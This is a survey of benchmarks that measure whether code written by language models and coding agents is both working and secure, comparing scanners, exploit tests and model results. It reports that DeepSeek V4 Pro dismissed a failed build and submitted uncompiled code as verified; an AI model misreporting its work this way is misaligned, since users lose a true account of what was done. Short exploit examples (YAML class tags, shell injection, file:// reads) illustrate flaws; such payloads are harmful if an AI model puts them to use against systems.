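*Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes a combination of checks that takes fewer resources. Bandit and Semgrep scan the code, a language model identifies possible weaknesses, and an agent then writes and runs exploits for selected ones in an isolated container. The paper's term for code that passes both scanners but is then successfully exploited is "Static-Pass Dynamic-Fail".

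### Why broken code looks secure

All four oracles tend to rate code that does nothing, such as the ZIP endpoint that returns an empty list, as secure because the risky operation is missing or unreachable.

Dai and colleagues found that methods for making generated code safer often remove the vulnerable code rather than fix it. They took 146 programs that worked but had a security flaw, all written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and applied four published methods to the model. Depending on the method, 20 to 69 of the programs came out "secure" but no longer worked. In 60% to 92% of these cases, the new version lacked the vulnerable code. One answer kept only the imports and the first line of the function, and others were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. The models in this study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

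Security rates for whole applications can also mislead, because exploit tests can't run against a server that doesn't start. Patir and colleagues don't report these rates in isolation for this reason. Counting every application without a recorded flaw as secure would give credit to broken ones.

Patir and colleagues describe a task in which a model tried to improve security by replacing the encryption mode AES-CBC with AES-GCM, which also detects tampering. Programs that expected CBC could not decrypt the result. The request had specified CBC, so the functional test correctly failed the code.

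### Static analysis against exploits on the same programs

CASE-Bench, the benchmark behind *A.S.E 2.0*, allows the largest direct comparison of oracles. Ten security experts built its 145 tasks from 144 real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. The tasks cover 28 CWEs and seven languages.

Each task starts with the version of a project from just before its developers fixed a vulnerability. The experts removed the code that the fix changed, typically about ten lines, and described its intended behaviour without mentioning any attack. A model writes the missing code. The harness then builds the project in a fresh container, runs the functional tests and replays an exploit. Each attempt has one of four outcomes: the project doesn't build, the code fails a functional test, the code passes the tests but the exploit succeeds, or the code passes the tests and the exploit fails.

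Six models produced 49,590 attempts, and 28,984 passed the functional tests. Yu and colleagues also ran two static analysers, CodeQL and Joern, on the ones that passed. They chose queries for the weakness each task was known to involve, and counted only alarms whose path crossed the newly written code.

| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis raised an alarm | 13,167 | 1,901 |
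| Static analysis raised no alarm | 8,778 | 5,138 |

The two oracles disagreed on 10,679 programs (36.8%) and agreed on the other 63.2%. Much of that agreement is due to chance. Static analysis flagged 52% of the programs and the exploit succeeded on 76%, so two unrelated oracles with those rates would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.25.

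*Precision* is the share of alarms that the exploit confirmed, here 0.87. *Recall* is the share of exploitable programs that raised an alarm, here 0.60. If 750 of 1,000 working programs are exploitable, a recall of 0.60 means the scanner flags 450 of them and misses 300. A precision of 0.87 means those 450 are 87% of all its alarms, so it raises about 517. Someone who trusted the scanner would report that 48% of the programs are secure, although only 25% withstand the exploits.

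A clean scan is also weak evidence that a single program is secure. In this example, 300 of the 483 programs that pass the scan are exploitable, so a clean result should lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the code is vulnerable only from 75% to 62%.

The precision of 0.87 depends on how common vulnerable code is. The analysers raised an alarm on 60% of the exploitable programs and 27% of the others. If only 100 of the 1,000 programs were exploitable, the same rates would give 60 confirmed and 243 unconfirmed alarms, a precision of 0.20. As models write safer code, analysers with these rates become less useful for deciding whether a program is secure.

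Some unconfirmed alarms may be right, since a program that resists one exploit can still have the flaw. Testing the analysers on code known to be vulnerable or fixed is fairer. On the projects' own code, the queries flagged 13% of the fixed versions and missed 17% of the vulnerable ones, well below the 40% of exploitable programs they missed in generated code. Generated code may be harder for them because it often contains incorrect defences, such as the off-by-one bounds checks that Yu and colleagues mention.

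The choice of oracle can also change how systems rank. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of choosing project code to show the model, once by static analysis and once by exploits. The two rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means an identical order). Static analysis favoured methods whose code contained defensive patterns, whether or not those patterns stopped the attack. The comparison covers one configuration of two analysers, and others might do better or worse. But the errors are too large for a scan alone to support a claim that a model writes secure code.

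### Checking the oracle before using it

An exploit test is itself a program, and it can be wrong. CASE-Bench's makers put each task's tests through these checks before they graded any model:

| Check | Required result | Tasks that met it | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Functional tests pass, exploit succeeds | 145 of 145 | An exploit that doesn't work, or functional tests that demand the security fix |
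| Patched version | Functional tests pass, exploit fails | 145 of 145 | An exploit test that condemns safe code |
| Independent secure version | Functional tests pass, exploit fails | 143 of 145 | Tests that accept only the historical fix |
| Version that refuses everything | Functional tests fail | 145 of 145, after repairs to 6 | Functional tests too weak to catch useless code |
| Repeated runs | Same verdict each time | 145 of 145, after repairs to 3 | Verdicts that depend on chance |

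For the independent version, a reviewer wrote a secure solution before seeing the project's official patch. The two tasks that fell short are still solvable, because the official patch passes them.

In the sixth check, a manual audit, people tried to exploit generated programs. Their verdicts matched the harness's on 95.7% of the programs, with a kappa of 0.90. This is far better than the agreement between static analysis and the exploits, but about one verdict in 23 is still open to dispute.

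These checks take a lot of work and limit what a benchmark can contain. Rebuilding an old project takes several person-hours. The makers rejected 41 candidate vulnerabilities because the old code would not build, and 30 because the exploit did not work. Flaws that are hard to reproduce are therefore probably under-represented, and models could be better or worse at avoiding them than at avoiding the flaws that were included.

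Most tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* come from an existing collection, CVE-Factory. Five security experts found that the collection's security tests were unfit for grading, so Wu and colleagues needed one more control. They report that many of the tests inspected the source text. Some searched the file for a keyword or an error message from the fix, and some never loaded the project. One suite passed after a single comment line was added.

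The experts and a coding agent rewrote both sets of tests for every task. The new security tests attack the running program through the same interface that the functional tests use, so a program that disables the interface to block the attack loses its functional score as well. A test that can't run counts as a failure. As a control, the researchers added every line of the fix to the vulnerable code as comments, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged. If this version passes the security tests, those tests depend on the text of the code, and the task must be removed.

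They also graded an agent that does nothing. It should fail both sets of tests, and it did on 754 of 762 tasks. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing code, so every attack failed and the security tests passed. The researchers withdrew those tasks, even though the fault would not have shown up in the joint pass rate.

The task description needs checking too, because a clause in it can force the model to write the vulnerable version or reveal the fix. Wu and colleagues used an agent with access to the fix to look for both defects, and the five experts then reviewed every clause. The agent that wrote the tests and descriptions ran on Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models tested. Qwen3.8-Max's score was in the middle of those tested, so any advantage was probably small.

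### When the tests themselves are wrong

Published benchmarks without such checks have let vulnerable code pass. Wu and colleagues examined the scoring code of several and found a flawed test in SALLM, a set of Python tasks. The test is meant to catch unwanted file deletion, but it checks only that the program prints the expected error message, not that the file still exists, so a program could delete the file and still pass.

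The harness can also score the result of a sound test incorrectly. Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs runs a public ranking of coding agents based on SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the harness decided whether code was secure by comparing the number of failed tests with the number allowed. In a task from the image library Pillow, three functional failures were allowed and two tests failed, so the harness recorded a secure result, even though one of the failed tests was the task's only security test. The same rule also rejected some code that had passed its security tests. A harness should look up the result of each security test by name.

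Missing test results cause a similar problem. Farinha found that in two of BaxBench's 28 scenarios the security tests end without a result by design, so they can never show that an application is secure. The score therefore depends on how the benchmark counts a missing result. In one of Farinha's runs, with Claude Opus 4.5, all the security tests finished for 23 of 28 applications. Exploits succeeded against nine of those, leaving 14 that withstood the full set of attacks. Yet the benchmark counted 17 applications as correct and secure, so at least three of them had security tests that never finished.

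Other faults in tests cause secure code to fail them. SusVibes takes its security tests from the historical fix, according to *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026). Developers write such tests for their own solution, so the tests may require details specific to it. Wu and colleagues found one such test for the web framework Django that checks whether the code calls a particular helper function. SWE-bench Verified has the same fault where it requires the name `get_annotation`.

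Endor Labs excludes the over-strict tasks from the score but still runs them (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). An agent is very unlikely to guess the detail these tasks require, so a pass suggests that the model remembers the published fix. The company inspects any such run more closely.

Functional tests can also penalise secure code. Farinha gave models written security requirements along with BaxBench's tasks. The resulting code was stricter and failed functional tests that code generated without the requirements passed. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with the password `pass1`. Another would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key. A third rejected the test's login request because it included a field that the specification doesn't list. This also prevented a security test from logging in, so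 the application's security went partly untested.

It isn't obvious who is right in these cases. A user who never asked for a password rule may be annoyed to find one, but published guidelines call for at least eight characters. Farinha replaced the disputed test values with ones that follow such standards and regraded the code of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. With the security requirements, its joint score rose from 16 to 20 of 28 tasks in one web framework and from 17 to 19 in another. Without them, it stayed at 17 and 19. Farinha wrote the requirements and chose the new values after seeing the results, so the exact gain should be read with some caution. Still, changing a few arbitrary strings in the tests reversed the comparison in the first framework, where the agent had originally scored lower with the requirements than without them.

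Tests can err in both directions, so a measured secure rate is an upper bound only if the tests don't reject safe code. In the example of 1,000 programs, 250 resisted the exploit. If variants of the exploit broke 7.3% of these, as they did on CASE-Bench's 40 tasks, about 232 would remain, and nobody knows how many of those would withstand an expert's attack. If some tests also reject safe code, the true rate could be above or below the published one.

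## Security of code from a single model answer

Published joint pass rates for single answers range from about one task in eight to about two in three. Differences between models explain some of this spread, but differences in the tasks and security tests explain more. Studies that give many models the same tasks are therefore the best guide to how models are changing.

### Thirty-two models on the same 119 functions

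Santos de Moura and colleagues published the largest such study in October 2026. They used CWEval, the benchmark of short functions that Peng and colleagues released in January 2025. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The 32 models came from Google and OpenAI, which keep their models' weights private, and from five developers that publish theirs. For each developer, the researchers chose three successive flagship models, plus the smaller and cheaper versions where these existed. Each model answered each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. The prompts describe what the function should do and never mention security.

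Each developer's newest flagship has a higher joint pass rate than the developer's first flagship in the study, but still has a functionality-security gap. With one attempt per task, this gap ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Developer | First and newest flagship | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 |
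| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M3 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (235B), Qwen 3.5 (397B) | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |

The rows don't show who improved fastest, because some cover about half a year of releases and others more than two years.

Google's place at the bottom is also misleading. Its functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94% while its gap stayed near 30 points, so its joint pass rate must have risen from about 38% to 66%, the largest gain in the study. The share of its working code that failed the security test fell from about 44% to 30%. The gap does not reflect this progress because it narrows only when the joint rate rises faster than the functional rate. The insecure share of working code is more useful than the gap to a developer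 who keeps any code that works.

OpenAI had made its progress by August 2025, when it released GPT-5, which had a gap of about 10 points. The gap was slightly wider for GPT-5.6 Sol eleven months later.

Cheaper models sometimes do worse on security. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 6 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code almost as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but less of it is secure, so a developer who tested only whether the code worked would barely notice the difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, has the same joint pass rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro and a gap 5 points narrower. The researchers compared flagship models with smaller ones from the same family 22 times, counting results for one attempt and for fifty attempts separately. Thirteen comparisons showed no significant difference, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

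CWEval is older than most of these models, so some may have been trained on its tasks. That could have inflated the improvement, but it can't explain why the newest models still fail certain tasks almost every time.

### Old weaknesses that persist and new ones that appear

Nearly all the models fail on two weaknesses, and both come from leaving line breaks in text that an attacker supplies. In log injection (CWE-117), a program writes such text to its log. The Python answers typically build the entry as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. If `msg` contains a line break followed by `[2026-10-01 09:00] Received: shutdown approved`, the log gains an entry for an event that never happened. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), the text goes into a header of a web server's reply. Line breaks separate the headers, so an attacker who can insert line breaks can add headers or write the body of the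 page. The models' code often checks that the header has the right type but uses its value unchanged.

Removing the line breaks takes one extra step, and the models can do it. GPT-5 did so in more than half of its working answers to the header tasks, though OpenAI's next generation of models lost part of that gain. No model does well on log injection.

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro have improved strongly at avoiding path traversal, the flaw in the ZIP endpoint. For each of the other newest models, at least half of the working code on these tasks is still vulnerable.

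Some weaknesses have become more common in code from newer models. On one type of task, earlier flagships wrote code that searched a text for a fixed string. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treats the caller's search string as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker choose both the pattern and the text. The pattern `(a+)+$`, for instance, looks for groups of the letter a at the end of a text. Given thirty a's followed by an exclamation mark, a simple matching engine can try more than 500 million ways of dividing the letters into groups before it reports no match. A request of a few dozen characters can therefore stall the server (CWE-400).

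Gemini 3.1 Pro also brought back two weaknesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated: integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage, and eval injection, in which the program runs an attacker's text as code. OpenAI's newest models are worse than GPT-4o at avoiding reads past the end of a block of memory. GPT-5.6 Luna does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest failure rates.

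CWEval tests several of these weaknesses with only one or two tasks, so a change may reflect how a model handles one particular function. The regular-expression problem is better established, because the researchers read the code and found the same cause in models from three developers. An upgrade can evidently raise a model's average while making it worse at what a particular project needs.

### Models take the route that the language or prompt offers

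The same weakness can be common in one language and almost absent in another. In one group of tasks, models write code that checks a signed login token. An attacker may be able to choose the signing algorithm specified in the token, so safe code must accept only the expected one. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go code and 71% of the working C code failed this security test, compared with 4% of the working Python code. The Python library does not decode a token unless the programmer lists the permitted algorithms, so almost every Python answer lists them.

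Python answers are less secure than JavaScript answers when they read YAML, a text format for configuration files. PyYAML, a popular Python library for reading YAML, has an unsafe loader that can run code hidden in a file. Among working Python answers, 80% were insecure, mostly because they used this loader. None of the JavaScript answers were insecure, because the JavaScript library is safe by default.

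C has the highest share of insecure working code for 27 of the 32 models. In C, the programmer often has to write a protective function that Python or Go provides ready-made. For example, to display a user's name safely on a web page, a program must convert characters such as `<` into harmless codes. Python and Go can do this with a single function call, but the C answers usually leave out the conversion.

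The benchmark's prompts also make some of these failures more likely. The Python prompt for the YAML task imports the unsafe loader, and the C and C++ prompts for archive extraction contain an example with no path check, and the models copy it. The same model would probably write safer code in a project that offers a safe loader instead. But real projects contain unsafe examples too, so the prompts aren't unrealistic.

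### Are newer models smarter but not safer?

An earlier study with the same benchmark, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), had less encouraging results. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and concluded that the gap narrowed only marginally for GPT and Claude and not at all for Llama, whose weights are public. They generated ten answers per task and based their main results on whether at least one passed.

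Their results for a single attempt are more encouraging, at least for GPT. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that the GPT gap in the earlier study fell from 36.0 points to 14.4, close to the fall from 30 to 13 in their own. These falls make it hard to call the newer GPT models "not safer". Cannavale and colleagues ran their newest GPT model, GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, so extended reasoning before answering can't fully explain the improvement.

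The studies also disagree about models with public weights. Llama was the only such model family that Cannavale and colleagues tested, and its newest version, Llama 4 Scout, had a gap of 29.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights are private, has almost the same gap, and all five developers of models with public weights in the later study narrowed their gaps. Whether a model's weights are public is therefore a poor guide to how secure its code is.

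Both studies found that no model family closes the gap, that log injection and header splitting persist, and that some newer models introduce memory errors that their predecessors did not. Neither study covers recent versions of Claude. The newest version in the earlier study is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and the later study left Claude out because the earlier one had covered it.

### Ten missing lines in a real project

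In CASE-Bench, models fill in missing code inside an existing project, rather than writing standalone functions as in CWEval. In the simplest condition Yu and colleagues tested, the prompt contains only a description of the missing code and the rest of the file it belongs to. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, attempted each of the 145 tasks three times.

On average, 56.9% of the answers passed the functional tests, and 12.6% passed those tests and also withstood the exploit. Another 44.3% worked but were exploitable, so only 22% of the working code was secure. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.6% figure, 9.3% to 16.2%, is fairly wide because many tasks come from the same few projects.

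The joint rate depends strongly on the type of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Tasks | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 16.2% |
| Injection | 42 | 13.4% |
| Access control | 25 | 2.0% |
| Other | 13 | 12.0% |

Access control is hard because the rule to enforce is usually elsewhere in the project. One task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system that once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The required permission is named in a different file and cannot be learned from the request or the visible file. None of the 18 answers in this condition was secure.

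This problem affects most of the benchmark's 145 tasks. Two experts judged whether a model could work out each task's security requirement from what it was shown. The description and the visible file were enough in only 38 tasks. In 99 others, the model would have needed code from elsewhere in the project, and in the remaining eight even that would not have been enough. A model can sometimes write secure code without knowing the exact rule, for instance by adding a routine bounds check. Still, the 12.6% reflects missing information as well as careless coding. It is a fair estimate for a developer who pastes one file into a chat window, but a less reliable one for an assistant that can search the project.

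### Complete web applications

In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in February 2025, a model receives a formal description of each endpoint and writes all the code for a web application's backend, the part that runs on the server. The benchmark combines 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks, giving 392 tasks.

In the original results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional pass rate, at 62%. Vero and colleagues also report a separate figure, also 62%, for the share of the best model's solutions that were either wrong or insecure, which means a joint pass rate of 38%. On average, about half of the working applications could be exploited.

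Models have since improved on these tasks. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports a functional pass rate of 81% and a joint rate of 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The joint rate is not quite comparable with the earlier 38%, because the researchers corrected two faulty functional tests and left out resource-exhaustion attacks, which they considered unreliable.

Their main aim was to produce new tasks that no model could have seen. GPT-5 wrote the application descriptions, the functional tests and the exploits. The system kept an exploit only if it gave the right verdict on two versions of a program, one with the vulnerability and one without. The result was 40 new descriptions in three levels of difficulty, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best score on them:

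| Tasks | Descriptions | Average number of endpoints | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BaxBench | 28 | 1.9 | 81% | 60% |
| New, easy | 10 | 1.0 | 81% | 36% |
| New, medium | 20 | 3.0 | 84% | 40% |
| New, hard | 10 | 5.0 | 83% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with joint rates of around 28% over all the new tasks.

The extra endpoints hardly affect whether the code works, but the largest applications are secure much less often. A bigger application gives an attacker more places to try, and one weak endpoint makes the whole application insecure. If a program had an independent 80% chance of resisting each attack, it would resist two attacks 64% of the time and four attacks 41% of the time.

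Stricter exploits are a likelier reason than size for the lower joint rate on the easy tasks, which have fewer endpoints and target fewer weaknesses than the original ones. When von Arx and colleagues tested answers to the original BaxBench tasks, their generated exploits flagged more than twice as many working programs as insecure as the experts' exploits did. The researchers read all 71 generated exploits and found only one unsound, so most of the additional failures are probably real. If so, the 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is too high. Prior exposure to the published BaxBench tasks might also have helped the model, although nobody has released reference solutions to them.

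Another way to avoid familiar tasks is to use private code. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 cases based on vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal software. The benchmark runs functional tests first and then attacks the code. A panel of model judges assesses flaws that are hard to test for, such as weak encryption.

However, its scores are not single-answer results, because when code fails a functional test, the harness sends the error back to the model and allows up to three repairs. The overall score also combines writing new code with repairing vulnerable code, includes some prompts that ask for security, and weights critical flaws four times as heavily as medium ones. Because of this weighting, a model that solved all 64 high- and medium-severity cases but none of the 34 critical ones would score 45% on a single type of prompt, despite solving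 65% of the cases.

The technical report contains no model scores. LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench*, a page on a website that collects results, lists only one model, Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B, at 68.3%, and doesn't specify the benchmark's version. The figure can't support a claim about first attempts.

### Veracode's figures

The security company Veracode has tested more than 100 models since 2025 on the same 80 tasks. Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode compiles the answer where necessary and runs its own static analyser on it.

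Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% for 11 models in summer 2026, compared with 55% in the company's first report. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Small differences in rank mean little because a six-point difference is about five tasks.

The averages for each weakness, over all the models in the series, are much further apart:

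| Weakness | Security pass rate |
|---|---|
| Insecure cryptographic algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

The overall score therefore depends mostly on which weaknesses Veracode chose. The average would be about 85% with only the first two and about 14% with only the last two. It is near 50% because Veracode included equal numbers of each kind.

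This also helps explain why Veracode reports a flat trend while CWEval shows steady improvement. Log injection, which models fail at in both series, makes up a quarter of Veracode's tasks but a much smaller part of CWEval. Veracode's average also covers a different group of models each time, which can hide progress by individual developers. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports 70% to 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, well above the usual 55%. The CWEval results also show a large gain with GPT-5.

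Veracode calls the failures on cross-site scripting and log injection an architectural limitation, because a model that sees a single function can't tell whether a variable contains user input. The CWEval results contradict this for cross-site scripting, since OpenAI's newest flagship also sees only one function in that benchmark and none of its working answers failed the test. Veracode's tasks may be harder because they avoid variable names that make the need for protection obvious. But if the function doesn't show where the text comes from, we can't tell from it whether the unprotected code is dangerous.

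The method has other limits. Veracode doesn't test whether the code works, so its near-perfect "syntax pass rate" means only that the code compiles. It checked a small sample by hand and found it extremely rare for code to be secure only because it didn't do its job. Static analysis also misses flaws that an exploit would expose, although Veracode chose weaknesses for which it considers its analyser accurate. The figures come from Veracode's own analyser, and the company gains from alarming results because it sells tools for finding such flaws, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

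A competitor, Checkmarx, paid for a study by Ilya Kabanov that did include functional tests. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 24% to 36%. These ranges combine short snippets with tasks set inside real projects, so they don't measure single answers alone. They do suggest that newer models also have low rates of code that is both working and secure.

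### Which figures can be compared

The main results look like this side by side:

| Benchmark and model | What the model writes | Security test | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE-Bench, average of six models | Typically about ten lines inside a project | Exploit | 12.6% | 22% |
| New BaxBench-style tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | A whole backend | Generated exploits | 36% | 43% |
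| BaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | A whole backend | Experts' exploits | 60% | 74% |
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A short function | Attack input | 66% | 70% |
| Veracode, GPT-5.5 | Part of a function | Static analysis | Not measured (68% secure) | Not measured |

Code length explains less of the spread than one might expect. The functions in CWEval and the missing pieces in CASE-Bench are both about ten lines long, yet their joint rates differ by a factor of five. CASE-Bench consists entirely of places where human programmers made a security mistake, and it often leaves out the information needed to avoid repeating the mistake. It also reports an average over six models, while the other rows each show one model, usually the best one tested.

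The two sets of exploits for BaxBench show that the security test matters at least as much. The denominator can also change the order of the results. In the table, BaxBench has a lower joint rate than CWEval, but a higher share of its working code is secure. Veracode's 68% isn't a joint pass rate, so it isn't directly comparable to the 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Scores are safe to compare when they come from the same tasks, prompt, tests and number of attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on CWEval, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Gemini 3 Pro on the new BaxBench-style tasks. The two CWEval studies used almost identical tests, so comparing them can reliably show general trends, but not differences of a point or two.

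A developer can estimate the result for a new request by starting from the benchmark that most resembles it. A self-contained function that converts a file is closest to CWEval, where the better models usually succeed. An endpoint that must respect a large application's permission rules is closest to CASE-Bench's access-control tasks, where a model that saw only one file succeeded about once in fifty attempts.

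## Security of code from a single request to a coding agent

A coding agent gets one request, like a model that answers in a single response, but it can search the project and compile, run and revise its code before submitting. This should help it write code that is secure as well as working. In most CASE-Bench tasks, for example, the model needed information from files it couldn't see, which an agent could have opened. Yet in a large test from October 2026, most agents wrote working code for about nine tasks in ten, and the best of them wrote code that both worked and was secure for only one in four.

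### What an agent learns by running its code

Compiler errors and failed tests show an agent its functional mistakes, but a vulnerability usually produces no message. The ZIP importer that passed all 33 of an agent's own checks is a good example. It comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench), the October test. Wu and colleagues removed one file from a Java configuration platform. The file's job was to import archives of settings written in YAML. Kimi-K3, a model from Moonshot AI, rebuilt it in 27 turns and about 19 minutes:

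1. It read the 208-line specification, which asks for each archive entry to be parsed as YAML, and eleven other files in the project.
2. It wrote a class of 207 lines that parses the text with `new Yaml().load(text)`.
3. It tried to build the project with Maven, which failed because the agent had no network access. It then found copies of the required libraries on the machine and compiled the code with those.
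4. It wrote a test with 27 checks and noticed that the importer would report success on a corrupt archive. It fixed this by reading the archive in a different way.
5. It extended the test to 33 checks, all of which passed, and submitted the code.

The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests. Kimi-K3 introduced the vulnerability in step 2. A YAML file can name a Java class after two exclamation marks, and the parser Kimi-K3 chose creates an object of whatever class the file names (CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data). All four hidden attacks succeeded. They used tags such as `!!java.io.FileWriter` to create files on the server, and one made the server contact an outside address. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects these tags, and passed every test.

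DeepSeek V4 Pro met the same Maven failure but dismissed it as a network problem, reread its code and submitted it as verified. The code didn't compile because it called a method that doesn't exist. Running the compiler would have exposed that mistake, but not the unsafe YAML parser, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had also used.

### One vulnerability, three sizes of task

Wu and colleagues built the 450 tasks in LSCBench from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, with three tasks for each vulnerability. Of these vulnerabilities, 115 come from public records and 35 from Java code at companies whose security experts helped build the benchmark. The smallest task removes the functions that developers changed to fix the vulnerability, the next removes the whole files containing those functions, and the largest removes a substantial part of the project, or all of it if the project is small. The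 agent has to replace an average of 155 lines in the smallest tasks, 1,782 in the middle ones and 4,120 in the largest.

The specifications describe only what the code should do and never mention security. Five of the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. All used their highest reasoning setting and attempted each task once.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three sizes |
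|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The top two models are only two tasks apart, so their order means little. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a low joint rate mainly because less of its code works. Kimi-K3's code works more often than any other model's, but the smallest share of it is secure.

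The last column counts a vulnerability only if the agent's code worked and resisted the attacks in all three tasks. Claude Fable 5 did this for 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, although it avoided 57 in at least one task. Chance explains some of this inconsistency, since the agent attempted each task only once, but an agent that avoids a vulnerability once may well introduce it the next time.

The models also avoid different vulnerabilities. At least one model produced working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, but all six did so for only 19.

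Larger tasks lowered the functional pass rate of every model. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint rate also fell for three of the six models, most clearly for DeepSeek V4 Pro (from 22.7% on the smallest tasks to 16.0% on the largest), although they write that it stayed flat or rose. That description better fits the share of working code that was secure, which rose for five models, including from 21% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They suggest this may be because the code around a small gap leads the agent to recreate the vulnerable original.

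The security tests check for the same historical vulnerability at all three sizes, so they can miss any other flaw in the roughly 4,000 new lines. The results therefore don't show that larger programs are safer. When von Arx and colleagues attacked more endpoints in larger applications, the joint rate fell.

Every task covers a place where a programmer once made a security mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and fixes that changed many lines. The 25% figure is therefore not the chance that an ordinary request will produce secure code. It is more useful for comparing agents and for showing that a high functional rate is weak evidence of security.

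### Which vulnerabilities agents avoid

Results differ more between types of weakness than between models:

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
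| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Agents do best at security when writing the code properly also prevents the vulnerability. One memory-safety task, from the image library libheif, requires a loop that follows references from one image to another. Five of the six agents wrote a loop that stops when an image has no references. GPT-5.6 Sol left out that check, as the original programmers had, and its code crashed on malformed images.

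Injection shows the same pattern. In one task, a service has to run the system's `mount` command with values that users have stored. Four agents passed the values to the operating system as a list of separate arguments, which no shell interprets. The other two put them into a single command string for a shell to run, so a value containing `; echo hello` would make the shell run a second command. Both versions pass the functional tests. Across all models, the joint rate was 34.7% for OS command injection (CWE-78) and 4.9% for code injection (CWE-94).

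In *server-side request forgery*, an attacker gets a server to fetch something on the attacker's behalf. A task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, includes a function that fetches whatever address the user supplies. An address that begins with `file://` refers to a file on the server's own disk. All six agents wrote code that reads any such file, so `file:///etc/passwd` returns the server's list of user accounts. The historical fix adds a check that the file is inside the folder for models. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its function before submitting, but only on local files inside that folder.

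Avoiding information exposure was harder still, with one success in 144 attempts. In a task from the software-inventory tool syft, the agents had to define a group of settings that includes a password. All six labelled the password like the neighbouring settings, so syft printed it whenever it printed its configuration. The specification may have encouraged this, because it states that the group appears in the printed output but not whether each field should.

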